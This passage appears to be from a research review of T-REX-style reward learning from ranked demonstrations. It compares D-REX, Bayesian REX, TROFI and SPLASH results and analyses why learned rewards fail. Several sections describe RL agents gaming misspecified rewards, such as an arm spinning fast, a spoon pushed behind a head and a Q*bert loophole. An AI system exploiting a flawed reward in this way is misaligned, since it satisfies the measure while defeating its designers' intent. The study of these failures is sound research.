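The workshop version's reward was worse in Breakout. A player that never released the ball had a learned return of 6,256.2, while the agent trained on the average reward had only 88.1, even though it scored 392.5 points. Idling also received more than twice as much reward per step. The agent evidently succeeded despite the reward, because PPO didn't end up idling. The reward used features from the original T-REX network with a new last layer, so this is the closest evidence that a T-REX reward could produce good play and still be higher for doing nothing.

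Adding two more ranked recordings fixed the Breakout reward in the full version. One was a game by the agent that scored 401, ranked above all the demonstrations, and the other was a game by the idle player, ranked below them. After the researchers refitted the weights, the idle player's learned return fell from 41.2 to −5.0, while the good agent's rose from 98.2 to 606.8. Somebody had to watch both players and recognise which was better, a step that T-REX doesn't include.

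### The same loss with different demonstrations

Bayesian REX reused the original demonstrations, so it can't show whether they were unusually helpful. The D-REX paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, is more informative about this because it applied the T-REX loss to new demonstrations, with a new source of rankings, on seven of the original Atari games and two of the original robots.

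The researchers again recorded a partly trained PPO agent, then trained a copy of it by behavioural cloning. They ran the copy at several noise levels, replacing its chosen action with a random one more often at each higher level, and ranked runs with less noise higher. They used 20 noise levels with five runs per level for each robot, and five levels with 20 runs per level for each Atari game. This gave them 100 ranked runs per robot or game, compared with 9 to 40 in the T-REX experiments.

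The table gives D-REX's scores with standard deviations, and the average scores of behavioural cloning and GAIL. The robot scores are true returns, not distances.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | D-REX / best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 ± 1,574.2 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 | 1.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | 972.9 ± 96.1 | −115.9 | 85.2 | 5.2 |
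| Beam Rider | 1,524.0 | 2,216 | 7,220.0 ± 2,221.9 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 | 3.3 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 ± 16.5 | 29.75 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 ± 88.4 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 1.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 ± 9.8 | 8.6 | −3.4 | n/a |
| Q\*bert | 770.0 | 850 | 22,543.8 ± 7,434.1 | 1,013.75 | 737.5 | 27 |
| Seaquest | 524.0 | 720 | 801.0 ± 4.4 | 530.0 | 554.0 | 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 ± 501.2 | 426.5 | 364.8 | 1.2 |

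D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, again using the best of three training runs. One of the eight was Q\*bert, where the agent used a loophole. The results are good evidence that the loss can produce agents that outperform the demonstrator from more than one set of recordings. They can't confirm T-REX's scores, because D-REX used different demonstrations and rankings.

The gains were smaller than T-REX's in most games. The paper reports an average improvement of 39% over the best Atari demonstration, excluding Q\*bert. That average includes Pong, where a drop from 14 to −9.5 counts as a 168% loss, though percentages mean little for scores that can be negative. The average improvement across the other five games is 81%, compared with 287% for T-REX.

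Part of the difference comes from the demonstrations, since D-REX's best demonstration outscored T-REX's in all five games. D-REX scored higher than T-REX in Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but less than half as much in Breakout and Enduro despite better demonstrations. Its automatic rankings may have been less informative in those two games, because skilled and poor players can differ in ways that random button presses don't imitate.

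The D-REX experiments only partly reproduced T-REX's original advantage over other imitation methods. In the T-REX experiments, GAIL scored zero in Seaquest and Q\*bert and lost every point in Pong. In the D-REX experiments, it scored 554.0 in Seaquest, 737.5 in Q\*bert and −3.4 in Pong, and beat the average demonstration in Beam Rider and Seaquest. Behavioural cloning outscored the best demonstration in Q\*bert, but only by about one standard error. The size of T-REX's lead over GAIL in 2019 therefore seems partly due to how badly GAIL happened to do in those runs.

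GAIL repeated its unexpected success on Hopper, where it more than doubled the best demonstration's score and outscored D-REX by 30%. This makes a good result on Hopper even weaker evidence that a method has inferred the demonstrator's goal. D-REX's Hopper scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation about three-quarters of the mean.

HalfCheetah is the better confirmation of the two because D-REX scored over five times as much as the demonstration, with a fairly small spread, while both imitation methods scored less than the demonstration.

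### An outside comparison on the robots

*Genetic Imitation Learning by Reward Extrapolation* (2023) provides an independent comparison of T-REX and D-REX with GenIL, a rival method it proposes, on Atari and MuJoCo. T-REX performed well on HalfCheetah and Hopper but only slightly outperformed the demonstrations, and its results varied more than those of any other method tested. GenIL did better on both, by a large margin on HalfCheetah.

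This result agrees in direction with the 2019 paper, but the gain is smaller. The original T-REX robots travelled 1.4 to 4.1 times as far as the best demonstration in those tasks. Better demonstrations could explain the difference, because they would leave less room for improvement. Researchers who use a method as a baseline also have less reason to tune it than its inventors do.

The large spread is more plausible as a real property of T-REX because the original Hopper results were also uneven, and the 2019 standard deviations probably left out the variation from retraining the reward network.

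D-REX did badly on HalfCheetah in the same comparison, which contradicts its strong result in 2019. The GenIL paper attributes this to behavioural cloning, which didn't learn a useful policy for D-REX to add noise to. That can't be the full explanation, since cloning also failed in the D-REX paper's HalfCheetah experiment, with a return of −115.9, and D-REX still reached 972.9. D-REX needs a clone that is clearly better than random play, because otherwise adding noise doesn't make the clone worse and the ranking by noise level carries no information. T-REX avoids this problem because it is given a ranking instead of generating one from a clone.

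Kaufmann and colleagues also used the method independently to train their 2025 baseline. But their comparisons came from training runs that went up to expert level, so the result shows that the method can train an agent to run, but not that the agent can outperform poor demonstrations.

### What would an exact rerun take?

The Atari experiments would be fairly easy to repeat. The T-REX project released its code and trained reward networks, and the Bayesian REX project released code and demonstration data. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* reports that one PPO training run takes ten hours or more on an NVIDIA TITAN V, the graphics card used for the original experiments. Three runs for each of the eight games would therefore take at least 240 hours, or ten days, on a single card.

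Training five agents per game would take about 17 days, and reporting all their scores would replace the best-of-three figures with a proper average. The rerun should first use the released reward networks, so that any difference from the published scores comes from PPO. Training new reward networks on the same demonstrations would then show how much the results depend on reward training.

Repeating the experiments would be most useful for Seaquest and Pong, the least certain of the original wins. On Hero, a new run that scored well would show that the original failure wasn't inevitable, and recordings of more failed agents would at least show what they were doing.

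## Does the method hold up on other tasks?

The T-REX loss has produced both good policies and complete failures on other tasks. In the most thorough test, reward networks ranked 93% to 98% of unseen pairs correctly, yet agents trained on those rewards did far worse than agents trained on the true reward. Learned rewards worked better with fixed datasets of simulated walking and running, where the training algorithm kept the policy close to recorded behaviour.

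### Accurate rankings, failed policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues, including T-REX lead author Daniel Brown, tested the loss on three simulated robot-arm tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

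The researchers produced demonstrations by making an expert policy take a random action with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 at each step. The largest dataset had 324 runs. Pairing every run with every other gave 52,326 comparisons, while the T-REX experiments had 66 for each Atari game. The researchers used the true reward to label each pair. They trained the reward network to compare whole runs instead of snippets, and gave it the agent's actions as well as the states. They then trained agents on the learned reward for a million steps.

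This test was easier than the original experiments in one respect. The demonstrations included expert runs with no added noise, so an agent could succeed without outperforming them.

In each pair of numbers below, the first is for agents trained on the learned reward and the second is for agents trained on the true reward. Each number is an average over three seeds.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
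|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

In the original experiments, the poor results on Ant and Hero could have come from either the learned reward or the search. In the later experiments, the agents that did badly earned more learned reward than the agents that did well, which shows that the search had succeeded and the reward was wrong.

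More comparisons helped in feeding but made little difference elsewhere. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, the success rate in feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%. In Reacher, the success rate rose only from 4% to 10%, while the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

The feeding result also seems to depend on the size of the reward network. In a separate experiment, a learned reward gave a success rate of 97.3%. Tien and colleagues don't explain why this is so much higher than 60.3%, but a larger network is the likely reason. Feeding was the only task in which larger networks steadily improved the policy, and only with the largest dataset.

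That experiment also tested the method with the features describing the food hidden. The success rate under the learned reward fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without those features, so the failure came from the network, which couldn't learn the right reward without them.

### Why did the arm spin?

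In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance from the arm's tip to the target and the size of the torques at the joints. The network also received the joint angles, the target's coordinates and each joint's turning speed. In the training data, fast-turning joints were slightly more common in states with a high true reward, so the network learned to give slightly higher rewards when the joints turned faster.

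A weak correlation like this does little harm on the demonstrations. If each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the reward and the arm never turns faster than 5 units, speed adds at most 0.05 per step, and most comparisons can still depend on the distance to the target. But an agent that spins the arm at 500 units earns an extra 5 on every step, which could easily outweigh the benefit of reaching the target.

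The Reacher agent did something very similar, folding its arm and spinning it very fast. The network had correctly ranked a run with a folded arm below a successful one, but it gave the folded, spinning arm a much higher return than either. The training data contained no states in which the arm spun that fast.

The type of network probably contributed. Tien and colleagues used leaky ReLU units, which make the output a piecewise linear function of the input, so a slope learned at the edge of the data can continue far beyond it. This can be useful if the network has learned the right feature, such as forward speed in HalfCheetah, but disastrous otherwise.

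Removing all the irrelevant features drastically improved the Reacher policy, and the policy performed worse the more of them the researchers left in. But the researchers knew which features to remove because they knew the true reward. In a real application, somebody would have to work out which features are irrelevant, and images don't come with a list of features to edit.

Removing irrelevant features didn't help in the feeding task, because the network misused a relevant one. It gave more reward for a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance between them. In most demonstrations, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where both measures fall together. Past the mouth, the signed difference keeps falling, so the agent got more reward by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

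Itch scratching was harder still. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network's inputs contained all the information needed to detect this, but it relied on simpler cues, and the agent waved the end of the arm in circles near the itch. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant features all failed to produce a policy that scratched. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

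### Four kinds of unreliable rater

Tien and colleagues also simulated raters who depart from perfect labelling in four ways. Their general formula for the probability that a rater prefers run B to run A is

P = exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r(B, t)) / [exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r(A, t)) + exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r(B, t))],

where r(B, t) is the true reward at step *t* of run B, H is the last step, and the sums run over all steps. A larger β makes the rater more reliable. If γ is below 1, early rewards count for less. They varied one kind of departure at a time:

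- A *stochastic* rater has β = 1, and so makes most mistakes on close pairs. If the returns differ by 1, the label is wrong 27% of the time, and if they differ by 5, less than 1% of the time.
- A *myopic* rater has γ = 0.99. A reward 100 steps before the end counts only 37% as much as one on the last step.
- A *skipping* rater gives no label when both runs fall below a quality threshold.
- A *mistaken* rater reverses each label with a probability of 10%.

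The noise significantly degraded the policies, though the reward networks' accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. The networks trained on labels from the stochastic and skipping raters were at least as accurate as the one trained on perfect labels, but their policies were far worse. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. The paper plots the policy scores without listing them, so the four kinds are hard to compare precisely.

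In the datasets for which the paper gives a figure, the stochastic rater got fewer than 3% of the labels wrong, and most of these errors were in comparisons between runs of similar quality. Adding more data with the same share of errors made the policy worse. This makes the 15% tolerance in the original Hopper test look specific to that task.

The skipping rater's effect is surprising because skipping a pair doesn't create a wrong label. But it removes comparisons between bad runs, from which the network may learn that some kinds of failure are worse than others. Kim and colleagues' bandit example also showed that missing comparisons can mislead a ranking loss, although different comparisons were missing there.

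The researchers also used EPIC, which measures how far apart two reward functions are over a chosen set of states and actions, and the results help explain why high accuracy was misleading. In the feeding task, the network trained on stochastic labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the one trained on perfect labels (0.165) on the data used to train the reward. On the states that agents reached during reinforcement learning, the network trained on perfect labels was closer (0.130, against 0.164). Testing on held-out demonstrations would therefore have led the researchers to choose the wrong network.

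### Can different data or more feedback fix the reward?

The source of the demonstrations is unlikely to explain the spinning arm. T-REX took its demonstrations from saved copies of a partly trained agent, whereas Tien and colleagues made theirs by adding noise to an expert. In an appendix, they compared the two sources on Reacher and found that the noisy expert's runs led to policies as good as those from saved copies, or better. They didn't report the same comparison for feeding or scratching.

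They also tried collecting feedback during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the existing runs, and retrained both the reward and the policy. The policies still did badly, even though the reward's test error was very low. This experiment was preliminary, but its result contrasts with the Atari work by Ibarz and colleagues, in which continued labelling stopped agents from exploiting the reward. *Imitating the Imperfect* similarly updates its scoring model with new data during reinforcement learning.

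Penalising the agent for leaving the training data didn't work either. The researchers trained a second network to distinguish the reward model's training data from the agent's behaviour, and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. The agent exploited the penalty too, and performance got worse.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) planted misleading cues in six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. Runs that go straight to the goal and stop there end with calm water, so a network may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere.

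Another study used the same kind of preference loss as T-REX and then trained agents with PPO. In a version of the water task with lava to avoid, the standard method averaged 8.70 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.83. The spread was wide because the learned reward matched the real goal with some seeds and the planted one with others. The standard deviations in the 2019 T-REX paper probably left out this kind of variation.

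As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose building a complete ranking one run at a time, each time choosing the run whose place in the ranking should most reduce the network's uncertainty. This raised the average in the lava task to 17.65 and reduced the standard deviation to 1.97. The average also rose in the other five tasks, though only slightly in two, and the researchers call the statistical evidence not particularly strong.

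### Labelling a fixed dataset

Researchers at the game company Electronic Arts and the University of Florence developed *TROFI* for settings where the agent can't practise. A game studio, for example, may have a huge collection of recorded play but no reward function. TROFI learns a T-REX reward from a ranked subset of the recordings and uses it to label the whole collection.

TD3+BC, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains the policy on the labelled data. It estimates how much future reward each action will bring and favours those with the highest estimates, but penalises the policy for choosing actions that differ from the recorded ones.

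The researchers tested TROFI on 12 standard datasets of simulated Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d runs, and on a 3D game in which the agent navigates a city. They ranked the runs by true return, so the experiments don't show how well TROFI would work with human rankings. The table shows averages of the published scores, scaled so that an expert gets about 100 on the locomotion tasks.

| Method | Locomotion, average of 12 datasets | 3D game |
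|---|---|---|
| TROFI, best share of runs ranked for each dataset | 84.8 | 34.5 |
| TROFI, same share for every dataset | 80.0 to 82.3 | – |
| TD3+BC with true reward | 82.7 | 34.4 |
| ORIL | 67.2 | 30.9 |
| DWBC | 56.8 | 32.2 |
| Behavioural cloning | 48.6 | 33.8 |
| TD3+BC with constant reward | 36.3 | 33.1 |
| TD3+BC with random reward | 25.0 | 17.5 |

ORIL and DWBC are offline methods that need some expert demonstrations, which TROFI doesn't. TROFI outscored ORIL on nine of the 12 locomotion datasets.

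*TROFI* reports that the learned reward sometimes beat the true one, but it leads on average only because the researchers tried ranking 5%, 10%, 50% or all of the runs and reported the best option for each dataset. With any single option used throughout, its average falls slightly below that of the true reward. Coming this close is still impressive, especially since ranking 5% of a Hopper dataset can mean ranking only ten runs.

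Part of the advantage also came from the scale of the reward. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the researchers rescaled the true reward to look more like the learned one, and the agent performed better. Rescaling adds no information about the task, so the learned reward must have been easier for TD3+BC to use.

The constant-reward control, which the original T-REX experiments lacked, is the most useful part of the design. In locomotion, the learned reward's average score was more than double the constant reward's, so learning the reward clearly helped. In the 3D game, a constant reward scored 33.1 and TROFI scored 34.5, so the game is a poor test of whether the ranking helped.

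Mild ranking errors lowered scores only slightly. When the researchers ranked a tenth of the runs and randomly swapped the positions of 20% of them, the score fell from 92.5 to 90.0 on a HalfCheetah dataset and from 34.5 to 33.8 in the game.

TROFI failed on a set of robot-hand tasks, such as turning a pen and opening a door. Its average score over 12 datasets was about 10, compared with 59 for behavioural cloning. The learned reward probably wasn't the main problem, because TD3+BC did just as badly with the true reward. Using a different offline algorithm with the learned reward raised the average to nearly 50.

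*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses the same approach for software agents that carry out business tasks, learning a T-REX reward from ranked runs and then applying offline reinforcement learning.

### A game with an opponent

In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) argue that T-REX and D-REX are poorly suited to long games against an opponent. They studied capture the flag between two teams of two boats, in which each team tries to grab the other's flag and bring it home without being tagged.

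They see two problems with comparing snippets. A snippet of HalfCheetah shows the same stride many times, but a snippet of capture-the-flag might show only an attack or only a defence, and comparing one with the other makes little sense. The second problem is the rule that the better snippet must not start earlier than the worse one. The network learns from this that early states are the worst, so the reward can't fall below its starting level when a team begins to lose.

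If one team loses by one flag and another by three, the narrower loss ranks higher. The rule can then label the end of the narrower loss, when the team was already behind, as better than the start of the heavier loss, when the score was still tied.

SPLASH makes four changes to the training of the reward:

- It compares whole games, keeping one time step in 40.
- It discards any pair in which the higher-ranked game has a lower score or a worse outcome.
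- It adds a loss term that pushes the reward at the end of a won game above the reward at the start, and the reward at the end of a lost game below it.
- It penalises abrupt changes in reward between consecutive sampled states.

The researchers recorded 50 games by human players and trained a policy to imitate them. Both the players and the policy chose among seven ready-made manoeuvres, such as "attack" and "guard". This policy won 99 of 100 games against a hand-written opponent, while a policy cloned from the basic steering actions won two. To get worse games for training the reward, the researchers made the successful policy choose at random at least half the time and removed games that it won by more than two flags.

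SPLASH and D-REX were compared using the same policy and number of training pairs. In the published plots, SPLASH's learned return followed the true score more closely than D-REX's, including on games played better than those in training. During a game, SPLASH's reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's reward was too noisy to show either clearly. Removing individual parts of SPLASH made its reward noisier.

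These results concern only the reward, because Crowley and colleagues didn't train an agent on it. Given the Reacher result, a learned return that follows the true score on recorded games isn't enough to show that an agent trained on it would play well. They also staged three games of capture-the-flag between real boats on the Charles River in Boston, but their team used the cloned policy. It won one, lost one and drew one against the hand-written opponent. SPLASH also filters its training pairs by the score and outcome of each game, which D-REX doesn't, so some of its advantage over D-REX comes from extra information.

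### Robots and rankings without raters

Two smaller robotics projects tried the approach on manipulation. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) ranked runs of a simulated kitchen robot by how closely its camera images matched a specified goal, such as an open microwave. They measured this similarity with pretrained vision models and totaled it for each run, so the ranking required no human judges or true reward.

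The T-REX rewards trained on these rankings ordered about 70% to 86% of test snippets correctly, and the returns they predicted correlated well with the true returns in four of five tasks. Policies trained on these rewards beat behavioural cloning in only two of the five, though T-REX had the harder problem because, unlike behavioural cloning, it didn't use the recorded actions.

Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) used a physical robot in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*. They learned a reward from ranked, imperfect demonstrations recorded as 3D point clouds, and report that training a policy on that reward was more robust than pure imitation.

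### What separates the successes from the failures?

The tasks differ most clearly in whether a single, visible measure of progress explains the ranking. Tien and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. With 780 comparisons, the network still gave a slow agent a higher return than an expert-level one. With 7,140 it scored them about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the expert-level agent much higher. The researchers attribute this improvement to the simplicity of the true reward. Results on the scratching task, which combines several conditions, didn't improve in the same way.

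It may matter just as much whether going further in the same direction is always better. This is an inference, but it fits several of the results. A robot that should run as fast as possible never needs to slow down, so a reward that keeps rising with speed extrapolates correctly. A spoon, however, should stop at the mouth, and demonstrations that rarely go past it can't teach the network that the reward should then fall. Pong had a similar turning point at a tied score.

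Such mistakes went uncorrected because the demonstrations covered too little of the state space. Few showed a spoon behind a head and none showed an arm spinning wildly, but reinforcement learning led the agents to those states. Offline training reduces this danger by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, which may be why TROFI did well in locomotion with so few rankings. But it also limits how far the policy can improve on the recordings, and T-REX was originally meant to make that improvement possible.

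The evidence that length itself causes failure is weaker. Capture-the-flag is long, but it also has an opponent and several competing objectives, so the SPLASH experiments can't separate these causes. Reacher shows that a reward can fail on a task with one simple goal and no opponent.

None of these explanations accounts for the conflicting results on LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. DI-engine's developers trained a T-REX reward on demonstrations from saved copies of a PPO agent, the best of which scored about −50, and their new agent reached 200. Tien and colleagues used many more comparisons on the same task and reached an accuracy of 92% to 94%, but their agents averaged between −747 and −6,272, while an agent trained on the true reward averaged 179. DI-engine's developers used snippets and a reward based only on states, whereas Tien and colleagues used whole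 runs and included actions. The two groups also got their demonstrations from different sources. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, so a failure on one task may reflect how the researchers trained the reward as much as the task itself.
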